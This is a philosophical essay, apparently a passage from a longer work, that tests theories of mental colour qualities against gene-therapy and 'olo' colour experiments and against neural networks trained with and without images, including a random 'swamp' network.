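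This is a present-capacity view, because it depends on skills that the perceiver has now, however they learned them. It explains the difference between seeing and touching better than the difference between crimson and scarlet. Hurley and Noë say that patterns of movement and sensation also differ, more subtly, within a single sense. But Ana moves her eyes and head in much the same way for both cards, so the view's explanation of how crimson and scarlet differ depends heavily on what those subtle differences are.

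### A third cone for two monkeys

In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) added a new kind of signal rather than rerouting an existing one. Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone, the receptors used for colour vision, and cannot tell certain colours from grey. The researchers used a virus to put the human gene for a third cone pigment into the eyes of two colour-blind adult monkeys. They estimated that the gene became active in 15 to 36 per cent of the cones of one type.

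A monkey earned juice by touching a patch of coloured dots among grey ones. The dots varied in size and brightness, so the monkey could find the patch only by its colour. The patch could appear in three positions, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The researchers defined a monkey's threshold as the saturation at which it was right 57 per cent of the time.

In more than a year of tests before treatment, both monkeys always failed to tell a certain blue-green and a certain red-violet from grey. About 20 weeks after the injections they began to succeed with both, though they needed stronger colours than a female with three types of cone. They could still do so more than two years later, while untreated monkeys went on failing. The researchers also tested other blue-greens to check whether the new pigment had merely changed which colours the monkeys confused with grey. The monkeys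 could tell those from grey too, and could also tell blue-green from red-violet.

Quality-space theory implies that the monkeys gained new mental qualities when they became able to make these discriminations. Mancuso and colleagues say nobody can know whether the animals have new inner sensations of red and green. Rosenthal could accept this as a doubt about what the monkeys are conscious of and still infer from the tests that they have the new qualities.

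The experiment suggests that a quality needs no history of selection, but the evidence is not conclusive. Some female squirrel monkeys naturally have three types of cone, so males may inherit circuits that evolution shaped partly for three-cone vision. The monkeys also got juice for correct choices every day, so learning could have given their new states a function as soon as they began to succeed. A historical theorist who relies on learning would still have to account for the first successes, which came before any reward for them.

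Gene therapy in people poses less of a problem for the historical view. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* reports on four patients aged 10 to 15 whose cones had not worked since birth. After treatment, two showed strong evidence of new cone signals in their visual cortex. The children's ancestors had working cones, so on Dretske's theory any colour states the children gained would have evolved functions from the start.

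### Olo

In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025) produced a colour that none of our ancestors could have seen. People normally have three types of cone, called L, M and S, which respond best to long, medium and short wavelengths. Their ranges overlap so much that any ordinary light that activates M cones also activates L or S cones, so in natural vision the brain never receives a signal from M cones alone.

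The researchers mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each subject's retina. They then tracked the eye's movements and aimed about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second at chosen cells. When they aimed only at M cones, subjects saw a small blue-green patch, more saturated than any colour they had seen before. The researchers named the colour "olo".

Five subjects made 222 matches between colours produced in this way and ordinary ones. The most saturated natural colours come from light of a single wavelength, and those closest to olo had wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres. Every subject who compared them had to add white light to olo before the two looked the same, so olo lies outside the natural range. When the researchers deliberately made each pulse land two cones away from its target, subjects saw the laser's ordinary colour instead of the new colours.

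Subjects could also use the new colours to tell which of four ways a red line on an olo background was tilted, and which way a red dot was circling. When the pulses were misdirected, they could only guess. Fong and colleagues estimate that even when the aim was best, the intended cones captured about a third of the light and their neighbours captured the rest, so nobody has yet seen what M cones would produce on their own.

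Olo differs from the monkeys' new colours because the experiment changed the light, not the subjects' eyes. If a quality space maps what people would discriminate with their existing sense organs, these subjects had a place for olo before anyone built the laser. On this view, Ana also has a place for olo, and Swampman had one from his first moment. To say this, Rosenthal would have to count the laser's pattern as a stimulus, even though it is a pattern of light on particular cells rather than a colour a card could have.

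A historical theorist might deny that olo is new. Subjects called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", so perhaps it is only a familiar hue at high saturation. But no natural light could have put anyone into a state with that combination, so evolution never favoured the state for indicating anything, and the subjects could not have learned from it before the experiment.

### Functions inherited from old mechanisms

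The theorist's best reply is that a new state can inherit a function from the mechanism that produces it. Millikan calls this a derived function. In one of her examples, the mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin has the function of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. If the chameleon sits on something no chameleon has ever sat on, its skin may take on a completely new pattern. That pattern still has the function of matching this background, because the mechanism evolved to produce matches.

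Colour vision could work in the same way. Suppose it evolved to compare the signals from the cones and produce a different state for each colour, according to some rule. A new input would then produce a new state, and the rule would determine what that state is supposed to indicate. This explains more than the claim that the state gets a function from the sense as a whole, because a rule can also explain why one state is mental crimson and another mental scarlet.

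Olo is a harder test than the chameleon because the chameleon's new background exists. No surface in ordinary light could activate M cones alone, so there seems to be nothing for the olo state to indicate. The theorist can compare the state to the lowest mark on a thermometer with a scale printed down to −300°C. Nothing can be that cold, but the rest of the scale determines what the mark means. Similarly, the olo state could have the derived function of indicating a blue-green more saturated than any real one, and the subjects' experience of the laser would then be an illusion.

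But a thermometer's maker chooses its scale, whereas selection acted only on the colours our ancestors met. More than one rule fits those colours. Under one rule, a stronger signal from the M cones relative to the others always indicates a more saturated green. Another rule is the same up to the natural limit but assigns nothing beyond it. Both rules would have served our ancestors equally well. The theorist could choose the first because it describes how the visual system works, including how it responds to olo. In that case, the system's present workings help to determine which quality the state has, and history establishes only that the state has a function.

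The monkeys raise a similar question about which mechanism a state's function comes from. Mancuso and colleagues noticed that the new ability appeared at about the time the new gene should have become strongly active, and concluded that it required no rewiring. They suggest that the signals may have used existing circuits for blue and yellow. If the monkeys' new states inherited their functions from those circuits, the states might represent things as bluish or yellowish, even though the monkeys use them to pick out reds and greens. If the functions came instead from circuits that evolved in females with three types of cone, the states could represent red and green. On quality-space theory, the answer depends only on what the monkeys can now tell apart.

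The appeal to derived functions defends the historical view against the objection from new colours, but it does not change what the view implies about Swampman, because his mechanisms have no functions to pass on.

### The same present with a different past

A direct test of the historical view would compare two perceivers who are physically alike now but have different pasts, and none of these studies does that. The amputees' bodies changed, but their pasts were the same before and after the operation, apart from the months in between. The olo subjects saw a new stimulus with the same eyes. Training with a tongue display changes a person's past, but it also changes the brain.

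This difficulty is also one of principle. In ordinary life, people's pasts affect how they perceive by changing them physically. Even identical twins do not match cell for cell. An experimenter could look for two people whose brains seem alike but whose histories differ, such as a printer who learned to distinguish two reds by practice and another who gained the ability from a drug. If their colour experiences seemed to differ, a present-capacity theorist would suspect a physical difference that the scans had missed.

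If the printers gave the same answers, the historical theorist would not have to abandon any claim either. Present brain states cause what people say and do, so the theorist expects people with the same brain states to describe their experiences in the same way, even if those experiences differ in quality. For the same reason, not even a real Swampman would help settle whether mental qualities depend on past discrimination.

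The experiments can therefore provide evidence against particular versions of each view, such as the existing-organs reading or the claim that a brain area's evolved function fixes its qualities. They cannot show which of the two views is correct.

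## What sensory training leaves in a network run on text

This difficulty remains with neural networks, because training on images changes the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs, much as practice changes a brain. But engineers can do two things with a network that nobody can do with Ana. They can keep a copy from before the image training and give both versions the same test, and they can stop supplying images without changing any weights.

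### Three pictures and three captions

A picture enters a network as a grid of numbers that record the light at each point. An image encoder turns this grid into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers that later processing uses in place of the picture. The weights start out random, so the first embeddings are of little use. Training repeatedly measures the network's error on some task, called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it.

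*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions using 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP has one encoder for images and another for texts, and training brings the two embeddings of a matching pair closer together.

Suppose a batch contains photographs of a crimson card, a scarlet card and a lime, each with its caption. Both encoders scale their embeddings to a length of 1, so multiplying two embeddings number by number and adding the results gives a similarity of at most 1. The invented figures below show the similarities partway through training.

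| | "a crimson card" | "a scarlet card" | "a lime" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crimson photograph | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Scarlet photograph | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Lime photograph | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

*DiffCLIP* (2025) sets out the formula for the loss. The first step is to divide every similarity by a number called the temperature. With a temperature of 0.1, the first row becomes scores of 8, 7 and 2. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with caption j, the loss for image i is:

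> −ln [ exp(Sᵢᵢ) / (exp(Sᵢ₁) + exp(Sᵢ₂) + exp(Sᵢ₃)) ]

For the crimson photograph, the fraction is 2,981 / (2,981 + 1,097 + 7), or about 0.73, which gives a loss of 0.32. The scarlet photograph has a loss of 0.13 and the lime almost none, so the average loss is 0.148.

This half of the calculation compares each image with all the captions. The other half, as *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) explains, compares each caption with all the images, working down the columns of the table. It also comes to 0.148 here, and the total loss is the average of the two halves. Nearly all of the loss comes from confusing crimson with scarlet. If a change in the weights lowers the similarity between the crimson photograph and the scarlet caption from 0.7 to 0.5 and leaves the other similarities unchanged, the loss falls to 0.060. Training favours such changes. By the end of CLIP's training the temperature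 was 0.01, which makes the loss far more sensitive to small differences in similarity.

CLIP's loss rewards distinguishing between images only if this helps match them with captions. If a crimson card and a scarlet card had both been captioned "a red card", separating the two shades would not have lowered the loss. CLIP's ordering of colours is nevertheless fairly similar to people's. According to *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), earlier tests of vision models suggest that CLIP comes closest to matching the fine detail of people's similarity judgements.

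### Adding an encoder to a language model

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Many current models that answer questions about pictures are language models with an added image encoder. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (2025) describes the usual method. The encoder turns a picture into a series of embeddings. A small network called a projector then converts these into the form the language model uses for words, so the model can process them in the same sequence as the words of a question. LLaVA-OneVision, for example, joins the encoder SigLIP to the language model Qwen-2.

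Training then raises the probability that the model gives the correct answer. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces. If the answer is "dark red", and the model assigns 0.9 to "dark" and 0.8 to "red" after "dark", the whole answer has a probability of 0.72.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, study models in which this training also changes the language model's weights, so the pictures could leave a trace that remains after the encoder is removed. But the trace need not be visual, because the training also gives the model practice with text about pictures. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes a "blind" training stage in which the model receives the questions and answers without the pictures. This stage gave the later visual training a better start, apparently because it helped the model use shortcuts based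 on what it had learned from language.

### Freezing and disconnecting

Freezing a network's weights stops it from learning but not from discriminating. A frozen encoder still gives different embeddings to crimson and scarlet photographs, just as a person who could form no new memories could still sort crimson cards from scarlet ones.

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves within a formal model that worked examples in a prompt do not enable a frozen language model to separate situations that its weights lead it to treat alike, even though it can seem to learn from them. Adjusting the weights for each new task can enable it to separate those situations.

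Disconnecting a network changes its inputs but need not change its weights. An engineer can remove the encoder, as surgeons removed Ana's eyes, or leave it in place and supply only text, which is more like keeping Ana in the dark. In both cases the network discriminates no images, whether or not its weights are frozen. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues discarded a model's encoder and kept training the rest, so that network was disconnected but still learning.

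Four networks are useful for comparing the theories. All of them are frozen.

| Network | Training | Image encoder | Present input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Text and images | Attached | Images, with or without text |
| B | Same as A | Attached | Text only |
| C | Text and images | Removed | Text only |
| D | Text only | Never had one | Text only |

A and B are the same network in different circumstances. C is the language model from that network, with the weights it had after training on images. D was never trained on images, though sighted people wrote much of the text it learned from.

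If images can affect the language model only through the sequence it reads, B and C perform the same calculations on the same text, because the idle encoder contributes nothing. A text-only test therefore cannot distinguish them, but they differ in what would happen if someone supplied a picture.

### Judging colours from their codes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked three GPT models to rate how similar pairs of stimuli were, based on text descriptions. They described colours with hex codes, which use six characters to specify the amounts of red, green and blue light. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair.

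The ratings correlated with human judgements at up to 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. The consonant figure is relatively strong, since two halves of the human data correlated with each other at only 0.46. When the researchers plotted GPT-4's colour ratings so that similar colours lay close together, they recovered the colour wheel.

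GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had learned from text alone, so they are examples of D. Their colour ratings correlated with human ratings at more than 0.6. GPT-4 had also learned from images, so on this test it was an example of B. Its correlations were higher than the average of the other two by 0.15 for colour, 0.16 for pitch and 0.16 for taste. Images are unlikely to teach a model much about pitch, so Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to richer training on text.

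A correlation can be high even if two orderings agree only roughly. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, therefore used a stricter test on 93 colours. They compared the models with 426 people who had typical colour vision and 257 who were red-green colour-blind. Their method ignores the names of the colours and looks for the pairing that makes this sum as small as possible:

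> Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Dᵢⱼ is the difference people report between colours i and j, and D′ₖₗ is the difference between colours k and l in the model's output. Γᵢₖ is the weight the pairing gives to matching i with k. The sum grows when the difference between two colours is small for people but the difference between their paired colours is large for the model. The unequal gaps between the six states on a ring identified those states in the same way.

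| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, given hex codes | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5, given hex codes | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Red-green colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |
| Chance | | 1.1% |

The RGB space represents colours by the amounts of light that the hex codes specify, and the LAB space adjusts these amounts to approximate perceived differences. Neither matched people well, so GPT-4 was not simply calculating distances from the codes. The colour-blind participants did far worse than GPT-4 on this test, so a lifetime of seeing colours does not guarantee the typical order either.

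GPT-3.5 is the clearer evidence about D. It matched only 11 of 93 colours, though its mistakes tended to be between similar colours. The gap between the models may not be an effect of images, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and amount of training data. A version of GPT-4 matched people slightly less well when given coloured patches instead of codes.

### Colour inside text-only models

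The ratings a model gives on request might not reflect how it encodes colours internally. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined the embeddings directly. They gave models descriptions such as "dark green" and "dull teal", and measured whether descriptions of similar colours had similar embeddings at each layer, or stage of processing. A score of 1 would mean that the pattern of similarities exactly matched the one in LAB space.

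For five text-only models and samples of 122 English descriptions, the best layer scored between 0.20 and 0.26 and was usually among the first few. By the last layer, which feeds the prediction of the next word, scores had fallen to between 0.08 and 0.17. Descriptions with ordinary colour words scored much higher. In one model, those that included a word like "red" reached 0.40, compared with 0.10 for those without one.

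The embeddings agreed better with each other across languages than with LAB space. For descriptions of the same colours in two languages, the first-layer patterns typically matched at 0.6 to 0.7. Loyola and colleagues conclude that the models learn more about how people describe colours than about how colours look.

That conclusion may be too strong. LAB space did poorly in the 93-colour test, so an ordering could be closer to the human one than its match with LAB suggests. A simple classifier using the sixth layer of one of the models also separated warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy. The embeddings therefore contain colour information that their overall pattern of similarities obscures, and a model could use it when asked for a rating.

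### How much do you experience a flower by smelling it?

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested more than colour judgements in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared how models and people rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Six scales were sensory, such as how much one experiences something, like a flower, by smelling it. Five were about actions with parts of the body, and the other seven covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a word is.

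For each scale, the researchers tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, fell short of human agreement in 8 of their 14 comparisons on the seven general scales and in all 22 on the sensory and motor scales. GPT-4, which had also been trained on images, fell short on none of the general scales, two of the six sensory scales and three of the five motor scales.

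The researchers then tested whether image training explained the improvement by measuring how closely each scale was related to vision in the human ratings. The strength of that relation accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in how much GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in how much Gemini, Google's model with image training, improved on PaLM. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take this as evidence that visual input adds something to language.

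The evidence is suggestive, but Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of image training because the companies disclose little about how they built these models. Marjieh and colleagues found no special gain for colour in GPT-4 over the average of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4 did better than GPT-4o, although both had image training.

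A model can also improve without images. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's performance. If a network can learn to give more humanlike ratings from written numbers, good ratings do not show that it has had sensory input.

### The same model before and after pictures

Singh and colleagues provide a better comparison of C with D. They compared two language models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo, with versions of them trained further with images, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. Each pair started from the same text-trained model, so this avoids most of the differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

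The model had to count rectangles and trapeziums. It received either a picture of the shapes or computer code that listed the coordinates of every line in shuffled order. The code determines the picture completely, but the model has to work out from the code which lines belong together and what angles they form. An answer counted as correct only if both totals were right.

The models with image training did well when given the picture, but when given the code they did about as badly as the models without image training. Neither worked examples nor letting the models write out their reasoning changed this.

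The researchers also looked for visual structure that might not show in the models' answers. They trained simple classifiers to predict the number of each shape from a model's internal states. They also tested how well those states could be matched to embeddings of the corresponding pictures from DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. On both tests, C and D showed about the same amount of structure, and both showed more than a network with random weights.

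A further experiment is evidence against one possible explanation, that language training had already given the models all the visual structure they could use with text. The researchers copied a smaller Qwen2.5-VL, removed the copy's vision encoder, and trained the copy to reproduce, from a drawing's code, the internal states the original had when it received the picture. They never mentioned counting in the training, but the copy usually counted better from code than either the original or the text-only model. It improved even on drawings with up to eight shapes, although it had trained on no more than four.

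Image training can therefore leave a useful visual trace in a network that now runs on text, but the usual method seems to leave little. This result comes from one artificial task with shapes, and a comparable test of fine colour differences might give a different result. It also doesn't show that C and D are the same internally. Their weights differ, and the tests covered only particular kinds of structure.

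### Asking a text-only model to see

The prompt also affects how closely a text-only model resembles one trained on images. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, which they describe as trained only on text. They gave each model 1,024 captions from Wikipedia and gave DINOv2 the corresponding pictures.

To compare the two, they found the ten captions with embeddings most similar to each caption's, and the ten pictures with embeddings most similar to its picture's. An item scores 0.3 if three of the ten neighbours are the same in both, and the overall score is the average across items. Because this measure uses only which items lie close together, it can compare networks whose embeddings have different lengths.

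The researchers then asked the model to imagine seeing what the caption described and to continue writing. They averaged the model's internal states over the 128 tokens, or pieces of text, that it wrote. The instruction to see made these states more like DINOv2's and less like those of an encoder trained on sounds. An instruction to hear had the opposite effect. Larger models' states agreed more closely with those of the matching encoder.

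One caption named nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice in an omelette. Without the instruction, the model wrote about where people eat the dish, and the neighbours included a species of lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the instruction, the model described rice, egg and shrimp, and the neighbours were other foods.

The effect depended on what the model wrote. Agreement fell when the researchers rewrote the text without sensory words, and also when they added random visual words to the captions. The instruction did not help when the model only read the caption without writing anything. In a separate test, a Qwen3 model answered questions about pictures from captions alone, and asking it to imagine seeing the pictures raised its score from 64.78 to 67.14.

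"Perceive" in the title is too strong for these results, because the text-only models received no images or sounds. The results show that a text-only model can infer from a caption what a scene would probably look like, and that its embeddings then group scenes more like a vision model's do.

### Do networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks improve, they converge on the same representation of the world, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, D should come to resemble a network trained on images without ever receiving an image.

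*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives some support for convergence between text-only models and models that accept images. It finds a vector for each word, which is the change in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. The researchers fitted a single rotation to align the vectors of a text-only model with those of a model that accepts images. When they rotated a word's vector from the text-only model and added it to part of an image's representation, the second model reported a different object in that part of the picture, as if the image had changed. However, the method defines each vector by its effect on words, so the match may reflect how the models name things more than how they represent their appearance.

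*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives conditions under which representations learned from text and from images must converge. If the text and images depict the same world, and training on each treats the same states of that world as belonging together, the best solutions are identical except for a rotation, which leaves all distances unchanged. Ordinary language models meet these conditions only in part.

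*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents the main challenge. Huh and colleagues, and later Wang and colleagues, had compared networks by looking at each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items. With so few items, a picture of a car may have only a few other vehicles near it, so two networks can agree just by grouping vehicles together. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for a language model.

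When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement between pairs of vision models, and between pairs of language models, was still between 0.35 and 0.62. When the number of neighbours was instead kept at 1 per cent of the collection, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of network therefore share broad categories but arrange the members differently.

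Short captions leave out visual details, which might explain the disagreement. Koepke and colleagues tested this with longer descriptions of pictures. Agreement rose with length but stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. On a measure of the whole ordering, it reached only 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between vision models.

Similarity scores can also reflect the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights had a higher similarity score (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). Random networks have learned nothing, so their similarity must come from something else, such as their shared architecture.

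For mental qualities, the loss of fine detail matters more than the shared categories. Koepke and colleagues found that vision and language models diverge within categories, and crimson and scarlet are close neighbours in a single category. But their pictures were of objects and scenes, and colour has an unusually large vocabulary for small differences, so the finding may not extend to colour.

### What text preserves

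Dalla Riva's theory explains how a text-only network could acquire any of this order. Suppose a curtain is equally likely to be crimson or scarlet, and a writer who can see it begins "The curtain is". The next word is "crimson" 60 per cent of the time if the curtain is crimson and 20 per cent of the time if it is scarlet. For simplicity, suppose the only other possible next word is "red".

A model that treats the two situations alike can at best give "crimson" a probability of 40 per cent in both. This makes it about 0.12 bits less accurate per prediction than a model that separates them. If writers used the same words for both curtains in every context, treating them alike would not reduce accuracy.

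Dalla Riva proves in general that a model makes the best possible predictions only if it preserves every distinction between situations that affects the text it trains on, and that the simplest such model preserves no others. Actual models can fall short, and Dalla Riva expects them to lose distinctions that improve prediction only slightly. So D could learn that crimson is closer to scarlet than to green, because the way people write about the three reflects this. Nothing in its training would lead it to separate two reds that people can tell apart but never describe differently.

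The order of colours in D thus depends on human perception, through what people have written. But D can learn this order without any images, so a human-like order does not show that a network has had sensory training. A low score in a comparison with vision models does not rule out such training either. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, CLIP's text encoder scored only 0.124, although it had learned by matching texts with images. A small network trained on the texts of 940 million web images scored 0.184, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.154.

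An investigator who saw only C's and D's text answers might be unable to tell which network had trained on images. Training records would show which one had, but not what the embeddings represent, which matters to whether either network has mental qualities. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough to determine what a network represents. D's embedding for "crimson" could have the same place in the order whether it stands for a colour, for the way people use a word, or for either one.

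## Which networks would have mental qualities on each view

C and D may give much the same answers about colour even though only C comes from training on images. Testing the theories also requires networks that do the same things with images but have different pasts.

Network E was never trained. A program filled it with random starting values that happened to match all of A's weights, including those of the image encoder. Network F has the same weights because an engineer copied A's file onto another machine. Both are frozen and receive images, so they now do exactly what A does.

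E is the network counterpart of Swampman. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) describe a language model that comes about in the same way, which they call "Swamp LLM". If A has 7 billion weights of 16 bits each and the program sets every bit of E's weights by tossing a coin, the chance that they all match A's is one in a number with about 34 billion digits. But unlike Swampman, E raises no puzzle about how its parts came together, because a computer can hold any list of weights.

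### The verdicts

The table shows whether each network would have colour qualities such as mental crimson. "Yes" means that the network has them in its repertoire, whether or not a state with such a quality is occurring, as Ana has her mental greens when her eyes are shut.

| View | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-space theory, exercise reading | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
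| Quality-space theory, existing organs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quality-space theory, restored organ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a trained adapter | Yes | Yes |
| Internal order, or structure alone | Yes | Yes | Rough ones | Rough ones | Yes | Yes |
| Structure used in a trained task | Probably | Probably | Open | Open | No | Probably |
| Evolved functions | No | No | No | No | No | No |
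| Trained functions | Probably | Probably | Kept but unused | No | No* | Probably |
| Present functions, on Nanay's account | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Yes | Yes |

All these verdicts are inferences from what the theories imply about people and animals. The asterisk marks the only cell whose verdict matches one in a source. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the states of their swamp model refer to nothing, but their claim is about reference rather than mental qualities.

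### What the networks can tell apart

A, E and F differ only in their pasts, so they get the same verdict on every reading of "can discriminate". An experimenter could map A's quality space by showing it pairs of cards, as with Ana, and varying the light or the position of the cards to see how reliably A tells them apart. A might give some cards slightly different embeddings without the difference ever affecting its answers. Rosenthal would assign those cards a single quality, as he does with Ana's cards 3 and 4.

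The "yes" for A is open to doubt. A colorimeter, the device a paint shop uses to match a sample, also distinguishes crimson from scarlet, and few people would say it has mental reds. Rosenthal can reply that mental qualities belong to perceptual states, which a colorimeter lacks, but he would then need to explain what makes a state perceptual and whether A's states qualify. A can at least compare cards, describe them and answer questions about them, but it is unclear how much of this a perceiver needs.

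B's encoder is idle, like a closed eye, so B lacks colour qualities only on the exercise reading. C has no encoder, so it lacks them on the existing-organs reading as well.

On the restored-organ reading, C has colour qualities because it would sort pictures as soon as an engineer put its encoder back. But D could also sort pictures if it were connected to an encoder, and this wouldn't require changing any of D's weights. As Coelho Mollo and Millière note, engineers often train only the mapping between an image encoder and a frozen language model. D would then meet the condition set for Ana, that she can tell the cards apart as soon as her new eyes work. One could raise the adapter objection again and say that the learning has moved into the mapping, which for networks is a real adapter. If only C's original encoder counts, C's advantage over D depends on C's own past.

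D does discriminate pieces of text. It never mistakes the word "crimson" for "scarlet", or for "lime". But Rosenthal's method needs stimuli that an experimenter can make more and more alike, and there is nothing halfway between two words. D distinguishes every pair perfectly, so the method puts no pair closer together than any other. The colour-like order in D's embeddings comes from how people use the words, not from any difficulty in telling them apart. On quality-space theory, then, D has at most an unordered collection of word qualities.

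If structure alone is enough for mental qualities, it doesn't matter how the embeddings came to have their order. C and D would then have rough colour qualities, since their states for colour words stand in some of the same relations as the colours. This is hard to believe. When Ana reads the words "crimson", "scarlet" and "lime" in a printed contract, her thoughts of the first two colours may be more alike than either is to her thought of the third, though she sees only black ink. A structuralist can reply that only the structure of perceptual states counts, but then structure alone is not enough.

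Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, proposes a different condition, which is that a match between a system's internal states and something in the world must help explain how the system performs its task. The states of a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not help explain how the frog catches flies. In a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, the internal states of three language models had an order modestly similar to that of perceived colours. Williams points out that this similarity could be a side effect, because the models may rely only on the order in how people use "turquoise", "navy" and other colour words.

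For Williams, a structure can represent something only if the system exploits the match between the two. Later processing has to respond to the relations among the system's states, as Paßler and Doerig also require, and success at the system's task has to depend on how good the match is. An experimenter could shift a model's states for colour words towards the order of the colours, then towards the order of the word statistics, and see which shift improves its performance more. Williams thinks that text-only models could pass such a test but that the evidence so far is inconclusive, so the table leaves C and D open.

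Williams also favours the view that a system's tasks depend on the processes that shaped its behaviour, such as training. No such process shaped E, so on this view E has no task to succeed or fail at, and its structure represents nothing even though it is identical to A's.

### Training as selection

The row for trained functions rests on the assumption that training can give a state a function much as evolution can. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) supports this assumption by classifying stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, as cumulative selection on a network's weights. The paper also considers the objection that mutations arise without regard to what would help an animal, whereas gradient descent calculates which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss and makes them.

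Randomness does not seem essential to selected functions. Ana's visual state acquired a function even though she did not turn knobs at random before she learned to reduce the yellow. It matters more that the state exists because of something it did. A single training step may not meet this condition, because the change comes before the new weights have done anything. But training takes many steps, and the loss on each batch depends on how the current weights performed. Later steps can also undo changes that made performance worse. By the end, A's state for crimson photographs exists in its present form partly because earlier versions of it helped produce the right words.

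Another difference is that animals reproduce, while training alters a single network. In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff discusses a theory by Justin Garson and Papineau that does not require reproduction. Nicholas Shea's theory, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends for neural networks, also allows functions that do not come from biological evolution. According to Williams, Shea recognises three sources of functions: natural selection, learning from feedback, and contributing to a system's own persistence.

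Even if training is selection, it may not have selected A's states for indicating colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that CLIP's states refer to things in the world, because its training rewards only matching images with captions. In a later post about their paper, they add that even the states of a model that receives images may represent only "patterns in pixel space" unless training has selected them for something further.

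That history would have to include pictures in which an object's colour differs from the colour of its pixels. For example, a white card under a red lamp can produce the same pixels as a red card in daylight. If the caption says "a white card under a red lamp", the network lowers its loss by using the rest of the picture to work out the card's colour. Training would then favour a state that indicates the card's colour and not just the colour of the pixels. Without such pictures, training would not favour one over the other. Network A was trained on questions and answers about pictures, which could include questions of this kind, so "probably" seems fair.

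Coelho Mollo and Millière see more promise in recent models that learn to control robots from images and instructions. If a robot's training rewards it for putting ripe fruit in one box and unripe fruit in another, its success depends on the fruit as well as on what someone wrote about it.

Dretske's own theory implies that no network has mental qualities, since none of them evolved. A more liberal follower could treat training on images as a substitute for evolution. Dretske thought that children have colour experiences before colour concepts. Engineers can follow the same order by training an encoder on images without text, as DINOv2's developers did, and adding language later. CLIP fits this comparison less well because it learns to group pictures and match them with words at the same time.

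Theories of present functions don't require a history, but they don't all favour A. Nanay ties functions to fitness, which a network has only if we count copying as reproduction. On that loose reading, telling colours apart helps A, E and F, because people keep and copy networks that do it well. It doesn't help B now, but it would if someone gave B pictures. For Schroeder, a state represents something only if some system keeps correcting it to match the world. Training did this for A, but nothing does it for a frozen network. On his theory, even A's states would represent nothing, unless the engineers who might retrain it count as part of the regulating system.

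### The network without its encoder

C's past and present differ more than those of any other network in the group. C resembles Ana after she lost her eyes, but it has lost more than she has. The encoder separated crimson photographs from scarlet ones, and much of that work happens in Ana's visual cortex, so removing the encoder is like removing her eyes and a good part of her visual cortex.

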